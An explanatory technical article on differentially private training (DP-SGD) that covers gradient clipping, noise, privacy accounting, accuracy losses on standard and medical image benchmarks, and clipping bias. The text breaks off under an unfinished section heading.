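# Why Differentially Private Training (DP-SGD) Lowers the Accuracy of Neural Networks

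## What does DP-SGD change in ordinary training?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard method for training a neural network with a mathematical limit on how much the finished network can reveal about any one training example. It follows the ordinary training procedure, but at every step it also caps how much a single example can change the network's parameters and adds random noise. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in its present form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide to the field, traces noisy gradient steps to 2013 work on linear classifiers and credits a 2014 paper with showing that randomly sampling the data reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee.

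DP-SGD is needed because a neural network can reveal its training data. Attackers have recovered recognisable images from a facial recognition system, and they can use membership inference to try to determine whether a particular patient's record was in a cancer dataset. DP-SGD protects against all such attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. However, privately trained networks classify new images less accurately than ordinary ones, and the accuracy gap is much larger on hard image datasets than on easy ones.

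### Ordinary training

A network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training starts at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's answer for an image is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so moving the parameters a little against the gradient lowers the loss.

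Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch. If θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size (the learning rate), B for the number of examples in the batch and gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i, one step is

θ ← θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many. Each gᵢ is a per-example gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that one image and its label would produce on their own. Ordinary training needs only the average of these gradients, and most software never computes them separately. Per-example gradients can differ greatly in length. An image that the network already classifies with confidence gives a gradient close to zero, while a mislabelled or unusual image can give a very long one.

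Training accuracy is the share of training images that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy, which is what matters in use, is the same share on images the network has never seen. The gap between them is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Abadi and colleagues observed that the gap widens with more epochs of ordinary training and stays small under DP-SGD. The smaller gap is a benefit in one sense, but a network can also close the gap by doing worse on its training images.

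### What differential privacy promises

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different networks. Differential privacy (DP) compares two such spreads of outcomes: the networks that training might produce from a dataset D, and those it might produce from a neighbouring dataset D′ that has one example more or fewer. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

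Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ. Together, ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. If both were 0, the data could have no effect on the network, so the network would learn nothing.

Abadi and colleagues call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one image-label pair, so the guarantee protects both the image and its label. A weaker variant protects only the label, treating the image as public, and lowers accuracy less. If the same photograph appears several times in the training data, its protection weakens with the number of copies. Some researchers also count datasets as neighbouring if one example is replaced by another. Ponomareva and colleagues describe this guarantee as roughly twice as strong for the same ε,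 so ε values from papers that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

The parameter ε limits how well an attacker can tell whether a particular example was in the training set. Suppose the attacker knows every other training example, can inspect the finished network, and starts with even odds that the example was included. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) gives the limits that the definition of differential privacy places on the attacker's false alarms and missed detections. These limits imply that, ignoring the tiny δ, the attacker guesses right at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)) of the time. For ε = 1, where probabilities can change by a factor of about 2.7, the maximum is 73%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. For ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981 and the maximum is 99.97%, which on its face is almost no limit.

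DP-SGD gives better protection than this reading suggests. According to *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), any one (ε, δ) pair only partly describes the protection, which is a whole curve of such pairs, and the most accurate short summary of that curve is the guarantee of a single release with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. For such a release with δ = 10⁻⁵, the same well-informed attacker is right at most about 55% of the time at ε = 1 and about 80% at ε = 8, which is a real advantage but far from certainty. Attackers who see only the finished model's predictions have so far done much worse than the theoretical limit.

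Whether an ε of 8 is large also depends on the setting. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, describes a survey technique from 1965 in which coin flips decide whether a respondent answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully. The reported answer is true 75% of the time, and ε is about 1.1. If the respondent instead picks one of 3,790 emoji, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time at the same ε, and reporting the true one 75% of the time requires an ε of about 9.3. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one, and say that a larger value is not sufficient evidence of anonymity by itself. For image classification, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, propose that everyone report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8.

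The usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, because the definition allows a procedure that exposes each record outright with probability δ. With 50,000 images and δ = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, such a procedure would expose 0.5 records on average. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not fail in this way, because when the bound for one ε breaks, a bound with a somewhat larger ε still holds.

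### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD adds three settings to ordinary training: the sampling rate q, the clipping threshold C and the noise multiplier σ.

1. Draw a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q. The batch size varies from step to step, with an average of B = qN.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: clip(g) = g / max(1, |g|/C), where |g| is the length of the vector. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
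4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, drawn independently for each parameter with standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by B.
7. Move the parameters against the result, multiplied by the learning rate.

DP-SGD adds clipping and noise to ordinary SGD, which already includes sampling, averaging and updating. Clipping changes step 2 because the program now needs every example's gradient, not only the average. Engineers often clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but there they can clip the average once. Clipping each example separately is slower and takes more memory. A naive implementation can be slower by orders of magnitude, but good ones increase training time by only a quarter to a half.

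A toy case with two parameters and three examples shows the arithmetic. Let C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (6, −8) | 10 | (0.6, −0.8) |

Ordinary SGD would average the raw gradients and get (1.9, −2.27), nearly all of it from example 3. The clipped gradients sum to (0.3, 0.4). Suppose the noise for this step is (−0.8, 0.5), a typical draw for a standard deviation of 1. The noisy sum is (−0.5, 0.9), and dividing by 3 gives (−0.17, 0.30). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by (+0.017, −0.030), whereas ordinary SGD would have changed them by (−0.19, +0.23). Clipping reversed the sign of the second coordinate, and noise reversed the sign of the first.

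A batch of three is unrealistically small, which exaggerates the noise. DP-SGD adds noise once per step, whatever the batch size, so its share of the averaged gradient shrinks as the batch grows. In their experiments on colour photographs, Abadi and colleagues used σ = 6, C = 3 and batches of up to 4,000. With a batch of 4,000, the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.0045. But their networks' gradients had far more than two coordinates, which makes the total noise larger.

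### Why both operations are necessary

Removing example 3 from the toy batch changes the clipped sum from (0.3, 0.4) to (−0.3, 1.2), a shift of length exactly 1, which is C. No example can shift the sum further, even one with a strange image or a wrong label. Without clipping, the shift would have been 10, and another image might have made it 1,000, because nothing in the design of a neural network limits the length of a gradient. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any possible record. According to *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020), the amount needed without clipping would make the computation useless.

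Clipping alone does not make training private. An attacker who knew examples 1 and 2 and saw the exact clipped sum could subtract their clipped gradients and get (0.6, −0.8), which proves that a third example was there and gives the direction of its gradient. More generally, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that an algorithm that always returns the same output for the same data cannot be differentially private except in trivial cases.

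With noise, the attacker sees only (−0.5, 0.9). That point happens to be closer to (−0.3, 1.2), the sum without example 3, than to (0.3, 0.4), the sum with it, so an attacker who guessed the nearer sum would be wrong. Over many repetitions, the guesses would beat chance by a margin that depends on the distance between the two sums divided by the spread of the noise. The distance is at most C and the spread is σC, so the ratio is at most 1/σ for any C. This is why DP-SGD scales the noise to the clipping threshold, and why C does not enter the privacy calculation. C still matters a great deal for accuracy, because a low C distorts more gradients and a high C adds more noise.

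Abadi and colleagues chose to add noise to the gradients during training rather than to the finished parameters. Nobody has a useful, tight bound on how much one example can alter the final parameters of a deep network, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Once the gradients are private, no later computation on them can weaken the guarantee. It therefore holds against an attacker who has the finished parameters, knows the training method in full and even controls the rest of the training data.

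### From noise to ε

Each step reveals a little about the examples in its batch, and this privacy loss accumulates. A privacy accountant computes the ε for the whole of training from the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. The simplest method adds up the ε of every step, which is valid but far too pessimistic for thousands of steps. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss more closely. For suitable settings, its ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ.

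"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After 10,000 steps, or 100 epochs, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier general rule gives 9.34. After 400 epochs, the figures are 2.55 and 24.22. The moments accountant's ε about doubles when the number of steps quadruples, because it grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Intuitively, a small q improves privacy because an example used in only about one step in a hundred has less chance to leave a trace, and an attacker does not know which steps used it.

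In practice, researchers usually fix ε and δ first, choose a batch size and a number of steps, and then find the σ that fits. More steps or a stronger guarantee then require more noise in every step. A better accountant improves results without any change to the training method, because it permits less noise for the same ε. Ponomareva and colleagues give a case with a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A later accountant, which tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss, lowers ε from 1.2 to 0.59 for one epoch, but only from 4.95 to 4.62 for 100 epochs. For this reason, Mokhtari and colleagues ask researchers to report which accountant they used.

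The privacy calculation assumes that every step draws its batch independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the data once per epoch and work through it in order, as Abadi and colleagues did for efficiency. An ε computed for random sampling does not strictly apply to shuffled data.

### The standard image collections

Research on DP-SGD measures accuracy mostly on five public collections of labelled images.

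| Collection | Images | Classes | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, greyscale | 10 | about 6,000 |
| SVHN | digits from photographed house numbers, 32×32, colour | 10 | about 7,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 32×32, colour | 10 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, people and scenes, 32×32, colour | 100 | 500 |
| ImageNet | web photographs of objects, animals and scenes | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 |

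The MNIST figure is an average over the 60,000 training images described in *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. The digits are centred and uniform in size, and simple methods already do well on them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training images for SVHN and another 531,131 easier ones that researchers may add. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so each of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images as a class in CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists all hundred classes. ImageNet here means the 1,281,167 training images of the yearly competition documented in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Some of its classes are very specific, including 120 dog breeds.

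None of these datasets is especially sensitive, and Mokhtari and colleagues would like to see more work on medical images such as chest X-rays. They still recommend CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for training from scratch, which means using only the private data, without a model or features learned on public data. Both datasets have a long record of results from ordinary training, so researchers can measure how far private training lags behind.

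## How much accuracy is lost on easy and on hard image benchmarks?

At a privacy budget of ε = 8 or less, training from scratch with DP-SGD lowers test accuracy by about one percentage point on MNIST and nearly forty on ImageNet. The losses on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fall in between. The size of each gap is less certain than the order of the datasets, because it depends on the network, the non-private baseline and the exact privacy guarantee, which often differ within a published comparison.

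### Results so far

Private training came close to ordinary accuracy on MNIST early on. Abadi and colleagues' first DP-SGD network reached 95.0% at ε = 2, against 98.3% without privacy. Vitaly Feldman cites early private results of 98% on MNIST, against 99.2% without privacy, and 82.7% on SVHN, against 92.8%. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) lists a later MNIST network by Papernot and colleagues that reached 98.1% at ε = 2.93, against 99.0% without privacy.

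Kurakin and colleagues (2022) made a first attempt at ImageNet in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*. They warned that a naive use of DP-SGD gives either an accuracy of a few percent or an ε too high to offer much privacy. Their best accuracy without outside data was 6.9% at ε = 13.2. The same year, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 32.4% at ε = 8 by changing the training recipe in several ways, including using much larger batches. The correct label was among their network's five best guesses 55.8% of the time. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, worked out rules for choosing good settings with less than a hundredth of the usual computation, and raised accuracy from 32.4% to 39.2%. One full training run still took four days on 32 high-end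 processors.

Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, first train the network on synthetic images generated by random processes, such as an untrained image generator. The network learns some general visual features from these images without weakening the privacy guarantee, because they contain nobody's data. DP-SGD then adapts the network to the private images. Tang and colleagues count this as training from scratch, but the table lists it in a separate column because the private training doesn't start from random parameters.

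| Collection | ε | DP-SGD from random parameters | Training without privacy | Gap in points | DP-SGD after synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 0.9 | – |
| SVHN | 8 | 86.8% | 94.6% | 7.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 81.4% | about 95% | about 14 | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.2% | 66.7%, clipping kept | at least 22 | 55.0% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 39.2% | about 76% | about 37 | 39.4% |

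Some rows are more reliable than others. The SVHN figures come from a DP-SGD baseline that Rao and colleagues ran to compare with their own method. It used batches of only about 250 images and no data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), so better tuning would probably narrow the gap. The private CIFAR-10 figure comes from De and colleagues, who used a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier that exceeds 95% accuracy in ordinary training.

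Both CIFAR-100 figures come from Tang and colleagues, whose runs "without privacy" leave out the noise but still clip every gradient. Ordinary training would probably reach higher accuracy, which is why the table entry includes "at least". For ImageNet, 76% is the usual accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. De and colleagues used a modified version that matches that accuracy when trained without privacy.

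Accuracy falls much further at smaller ε. With a smaller Wide ResNet, De and colleagues' recipe reaches 56.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 79.5% at ε = 8. Pretraining on synthetic images helps more at ε = 1, where it raises CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 15 points to 72.3%, than at ε = 8, where it adds about 6 points. On ImageNet, Tang and colleagues trained only a final layer on features learned from synthetic images, to save computation, and reached 26.5% at ε = 1.

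Tang and colleagues' CIFAR figures appear to be the highest as of late 2026 among results that protect both image and label, but it is hard to be sure because nobody keeps a complete record. Mokhtari and colleagues set up a public leaderboard, but its only ImageNet entry without public data is still the 32.4% from 2022. Researchers' claims of a new record can also be wrong. *DiSK* (2024) presents a method that filters noise out of the gradients, and lists its 42.0% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8 as an improvement on the previous best of 40.6%. Tang and colleagues had reached 44.2% a year earlier with plain DP-SGD, which was only their baseline.

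### What makes a benchmark hard for private training

The loss in accuracy plausibly depends on how many classes a dataset has, how many images each class has, and how much the images within a class vary. The table as a whole doesn't isolate the effect of each, because the five datasets differ in several ways at once and the networks differ too. Comparing certain pairs of rows is more informative.

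CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow the cleanest comparison because they have the same number and size of training images, and Tang and colleagues trained the same network on both with the same batch size (4,096), number of steps (2,468) and noise multiplier (2.6) at ε = 8. After initial training on synthetic images, the network lost 6.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16.7 on CIFAR-100, compared with the same training without noise. An average batch holds about 410 images of each CIFAR-10 class but only about 41 of each CIFAR-100 class, so each CIFAR-100 class has a tenth as many images to outweigh the same noise.

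Tang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that noise is more likely to push an image over a class boundary when there are many classes. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 can't show which explanation is right, because CIFAR-100 has both ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class. Tang and colleagues also note that settings chosen for CIFAR-10 are probably not the best for CIFAR-100, and that longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

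MNIST and SVHN have the same number of classes and a similar number of images per class. Yet the accuracy gap is about one point on MNIST and about eight on SVHN, even though the SVHN run had the looser privacy budget. SVHN's house numbers vary much more in colour, typeface and lighting than MNIST's digits. Weak tuning of the SVHN baseline probably accounts for part of the difference, but the comparison suggests that variety within a class affects the gap by itself.

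Private training loses more accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, even though ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images and more images per class. A larger dataset normally helps private training because each example makes up a smaller share of the total. The larger loss on ImageNet could come from its having ten times as many classes, from some of those classes being hard to tell apart, or from its images being larger and more varied.

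The loss in percentage points grows steadily down the table, but the relative increase in errors does not. Private training multiplies the error rate by about 1.9 on MNIST, 2.4 on SVHN, 3.7 on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 on ImageNet. (The CIFAR-100 multiple is too low because its baseline includes clipping.) Ordinary training also makes more errors on hard datasets, so a method that roughly doubled the error rate everywhere would lose one point on MNIST and more than twenty on ImageNet. The gap in points therefore overstates how much more difficulty reduces the accuracy of private training than that of ordinary training. The loss in points still matters more to someone who needs a working classifier, because a network that is right 39% of the time on ImageNet is of little use for most purposes.

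### Medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues tested whether progress on the standard collections carries over to two medical ones. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, and a network must identify which of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, each X-ray shows. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of the retina, which a network must grade from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye damage.

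For these two datasets Mokhtari and colleagues report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a condition than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. They trained for 20 epochs with batches of 1,024, repeated each run three times, and tried several kinds of network:

- a ScatterNet, which extracts features with fixed mathematical filters that nobody trains, followed by a trained linear layer or a small convolutional network (the standard kind for images)
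- a Wide ResNet, trained from scratch, pre-trained on synthetic images in the manner of Tang and colleagues, or pre-trained on a shrunken copy of ImageNet
- CLIP, a large model that other researchers had pre-trained on huge numbers of captioned web images, followed by a small trained network.

The first four rows of each table use no public images. The last column gives training without privacy.

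| EyePACS, test AUC (%) | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet, linear layer | 59.8 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| ScatterNet, small convolutional network | 63.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Wide ResNet, synthetic images, last layer only | 61.6 | 63.3 | 63.7 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| Wide ResNet from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet, last layer only | 67.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
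| Wide ResNet, ImageNet, all layers | 69.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| Largest CLIP model, small network | 65.5 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

| CheXpert, test AUC (%) | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet, linear layer | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| ScatterNet, small convolutional network | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Wide ResNet, synthetic images, last layer only | 76.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
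| Wide ResNet from scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet, last layer only | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet, all layers | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Largest CLIP model, small network | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

The best published results are much higher. Mokhtari and colleagues cite AUCs of 95.1% on EyePACS and 93.7% on CheXpert without privacy, and 89.2% on CheXpert at ε = 8, all using models pre-trained on public data.

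A small gap between private and non-private results in these tables can mean that the model does poorly even without privacy. On CheXpert at ε = 8, the ScatterNet with a linear layer loses only 0.6 points to privacy, but it is too simple to do much better without it. The Wide ResNet trained from scratch loses 8.6 points there because it learns much more with ordinary training. On EyePACS, the same network loses only 4.3 points because it learns little with or without privacy.

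Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. They give three kinds of evidence, of unequal strength.

Mokhtari and colleagues re-ran the techniques that De and colleagues had combined for CIFAR-10, adding them one at a time at ε = 3. They report that the techniques helped almost consistently on CIFAR-10 but had mixed results on medical images. Larger batches helped on CheXpert in 80% of the experiments but did not help on EyePACS. With the number of epochs fixed, EyePACS allows only about 700 training steps, against more than 4,000 for CheXpert, and larger batches reduce that number further. The contrast between CIFAR-10 and the medical images looks weaker for the ScatterNet with a convolutional network. Normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 55.2% to 68.3% and its EyePACS AUC from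 57.1% to 66.4%. The other techniques together then changed the result by less than half a point on either dataset.

The second, more convincing kind of evidence is the ranking of methods. The Wide ResNet trained from scratch, the type of network De and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 results, came last on EyePACS at every ε. Tang and colleagues' synthetic images, which gave the best CIFAR-10 results, did worse on CheXpert than the ScatterNet's fixed filters. On EyePACS they did better than the ScatterNet with a linear layer but worse than the ScatterNet with a convolutional network.

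Mokhtari and colleagues compare scores on CIFAR-10 directly with scores on medical images, but they do not always use the same measure. They contrast a "zero-shot accuracy" of 99.75% on CIFAR-10 for the largest CLIP model (zero-shot means that the model has seen no CIFAR-10 images) with AUCs of 59.11% on CheXpert and 50.73% on EyePACS. The 99.75% is probably an AUC too. Their tables give CIFAR-10 results for a smaller CLIP model as unlabelled pairs, such as 99.75 followed by 94.57 in brackets. The first number is almost certainly AUC and the second accuracy, because one network cannot have two accuracies on the same test. An AUC far above the accuracy is also normal with ten classes, since the right class often ranks near the top without coming first. They also compare a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 94.7% at ε = 1 with medical AUCs of 78.52% and 71.00%, which are different measures. CLIP does much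 worse on the medical images than on CIFAR-10, but these figures do not show by how much.

Results on CheXpert also vary widely between research groups. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), private networks trained from random starting parameters score between 52.9 and 53.8 on CheXpert for budgets from ε = 1 to 9, on a scale where 50 is guessing, and the non-private network scores 64.9. Mokhtari and colleagues' from-scratch network scored 76.9 to 78.7 with privacy and 87.3 without. On VinDr-CXR, one of four other chest X-ray collections in the 2026 paper, private and ordinary training from random parameters both score about 52, because neither network learns anything useful.

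### Comparisons that are not like for like

*When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) calls the comparison between its from-scratch results and those of earlier papers "contextual rather than controlled", because the methods differ in network, optimizer, privacy accountant and assumptions about data. The same caution applies to most tables of private results, including the first one above. Several of these differences can change accuracy by more than the effect a comparison is meant to measure.

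**Public pre-training** has the largest effect on reported accuracy. At ε = 8, the best from-scratch accuracy on ImageNet is about 39%. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports 88.5% at the same ε and δ with a network first trained on public images. Kurakin and colleagues' headline result of 47.9% at ε = 10 also used public pre-training, on the Places365 collection of scene photographs. The leaderboard's *FAQ* describes separate tables for no public data, for two named public collections and for anything else. It also allows entries at ε = 0, for models that never used the private data. Mokhtari and colleagues want these entries included because a private result can look like a new best when a public model already does better without any private training.

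The choice of non-private baseline can more than double the measured loss in accuracy. Tang and colleagues' private accuracy of 85.3% on CIFAR-10 is about 6 points below their own run without noise, which still clips gradients, and about 10 points below an ordinary Wide ResNet. It is 14 points below the 99.5% that they quote as the non-private state of the art, which comes from a much larger network pretrained on a huge outside image collection. Uneven tuning can even make a private network look more accurate than a non-private one. Mokhtari and colleagues' ScatterNet with a convolutional network has a non-private AUC of 80.7% on CheXpert, but the same kind of network reached 82.2% with privacy at ε = 3 once they had added the extra techniques. The private version scored higher because more work had gone into it.

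The privacy accounting method and the choice of test images matter less, but they can still decide which method holds a record. *DiSK* re-ran De and colleagues' ImageNet method with updated privacy accounting and got 33.56% instead of the published 32.4%, a gain of more than a point with no change to the training method, though chance differences between runs may explain some of it. The same network scored 36.35% on validation images, so a paper that quoted validation accuracy would appear to be almost three points ahead. DiSK's own method reached 36.89% on the test images and 40% on the validation images.

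Researchers usually choose settings by training many networks on the same private images and keeping the best, but the reported ε usually covers only one run. The CIFAR search for DiSK included 80 combinations of training length, batch size and learning rate, not counting the settings specific to DiSK. The researchers chose the best combination by its accuracy on the test set, which also makes the reported accuracy somewhat too high. De and colleagues avoided this bias on ImageNet by setting aside 10,000 training images for tuning. DiSK also used fixed-size batches, so its stated ε may not be exact, as with shuffled data.

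**Weaker guarantees** are the hardest to spot, because the ε looks the same. Rao and colleagues' method protects only the images and treats the labels as public, so its results are not directly comparable with those of DP-SGD. They report 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, more than 10 points above Tang and colleagues' result, and 88.61% at ε = 8, against 92.35% without privacy. On MNIST they report 99.28% at ε = 0.5, against 99.51% without privacy. Treating labels as public may be reasonable where a diagnosis is already in a public registry and the scan is not, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DP-SGD's protection is stronger.

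A more serious problem with the method is where it adds noise. For each image, the network outputs a list of class probabilities. The method replaces this list with a random one drawn from a distribution that depends on it, then computes the loss from the random list and the true label. It does not clip gradients or add noise to them. Rao and colleagues argue that the gradient must be private because the random lists are private and computing the gradient uses nothing else about the images.

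The last step of this argument is wrong because the gradient depends on the image itself as well as on the network's output. If the first layer connects to every pixel, for example, the gradient for each of its units is the image multiplied by a single number. The parameter update therefore uses the unprotected image. The rule that later computation cannot weaken a privacy guarantee does not apply here, because it covers only computations that don't use the raw data again. The published proof therefore does not establish the stated ε, even for the images alone. If the real protection were weaker than claimed, one would expect high accuracy at a very small stated ε.

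The leaderboard has a verification system because of errors like this. Its *FAQ* points out that a private result depends on a mathematical proof as well as an experiment, and that a mistake in the proof can invalidate the result. Every new entry starts as unverified, and anyone can then submit confirmation that they have reproduced the accuracy and believe the proof is correct.

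## How does clipping distort what a network learns?

Clipping keeps the direction of each example's gradient, but it can change the direction of their average because it shortens some gradients and not others. In the toy batch of three examples, the ordinary average was (1.9, −2.27) and the clipped average was (0.1, 0.13). The angle between them is about 103 degrees, so a small step based on the clipped average would slightly raise the batch's loss even without noise.

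Clipping the average gradient once, as in ordinary training, is much safer than clipping each example's gradient separately, as DP-SGD must. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) shows that clipping the gradient of the whole training set changes only the length of each step. Training is slower at first, but the gradient eventually becomes shorter than C, and clipping then has no effect. This guarantee fails when each example is clipped separately.

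### Nine points at 0 and one at 10

A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show the problem. Suppose the data are ten numbers, nine equal to 0 and one equal to 10, and the loss on a number a is half the squared distance, (θ − a)²/2. The gradient is then θ − a. Ordinary training settles where the ten gradients add up to zero:

9θ + (θ − 10) = 0, so θ = 1

This is the mean of the data. Now let C = 1. At θ = 1, the nine common points each have a gradient of 1, which clipping leaves alone. The tenth has a gradient of −9, which clipping reduces to −1. The sum is 8 instead of 0, so training lowers θ until the nine small gradients balance the clipped one:

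9θ − 1 = 0, so θ = 1/9

Clipping limits the rare point's gradient to size 1, however far away the point is. Moving it from 10 to 1,000 would raise the mean to 100 but leave the clipped answer at 1/9. More training does not help, because the clipped gradients cancel at 1/9. With the rare point at 10, the answer is C/9 for any clipping threshold C up to 9, and equals the true mean of 1 for any larger C.

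Clipping bias is the difference between the average clipped gradient and the true average gradient. At θ = 1 the true average is 0 and the clipped average is 0.8, so the bias is 0.8. The noise in DP-SGD is zero on average, so it partly cancels out over many steps, but the bias pushes the same way at every step, and a larger batch does not reduce it.

Clipping can also stop training too early. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example in which a single parameter θ is fitted to two data points, −3 and 3. The best value of θ is 0. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the two clipped gradients cancel whenever θ is between −2 and 2, so training without noise stops wherever it enters that range.

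### When the bias vanishes

The simplest way to avoid clipping bias is to choose a C larger than the length of any example's gradient near the solution. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) proves, under an assumption of this kind, that the bias fades as training goes on. For a neural network, however, nobody knows in advance how large C must be, and a larger C requires more noise.

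Chen and colleagues found another condition, which does not depend on C being large. They assume that the per-example gradients are symmetric around their average, so that every deviation from the average has an equally common opposite. The clipped average then never points against the true gradient. Let g be the true gradient, and let P be the share of examples whose gradients lie within C/4 of g. The inner product of g with the average clipped gradient, which measures how far the two agree, is at least

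- P · |g|², if |g| is at most ¾C
- P · ¾C · |g|, if |g| is larger.

Symmetry therefore prevents clipping from reversing the average gradient, but it does not guarantee progress. The points at −3 and 3 are symmetric, yet neither gradient lies within C/4 of the average, so P = 0 and no progress is guaranteed. Symmetry is also not always necessary. If the long gradients mostly point in roughly the same direction as the average, clipping them does not reverse it. The harmful case is the nine-and-one example, where the single long gradient points against the other nine.

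Chen and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by training small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, using C = 1 and σ = 1.1. They plotted the per-example gradients projected onto random two-dimensional planes. The plots were lopsided before training and became more symmetric with each epoch. The angles between individual gradients and the true gradient were also spread about evenly on both sides of a right angle. Chen and colleagues conclude that this symmetry explains why DP-SGD works with small thresholds.

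This is reasonable evidence about most of the data but weak evidence about rare examples. Random projections of high-dimensional data tend to look like symmetric bell curves whatever the data's original shape, and a few hundred unusual images among 50,000 would hardly show in such a plot. Chen and colleagues also note that earlier work on language networks got its best results with a clipping threshold of about 10, which could mean that gradients are less symmetric in those networks.

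### How far from the optimum training stops

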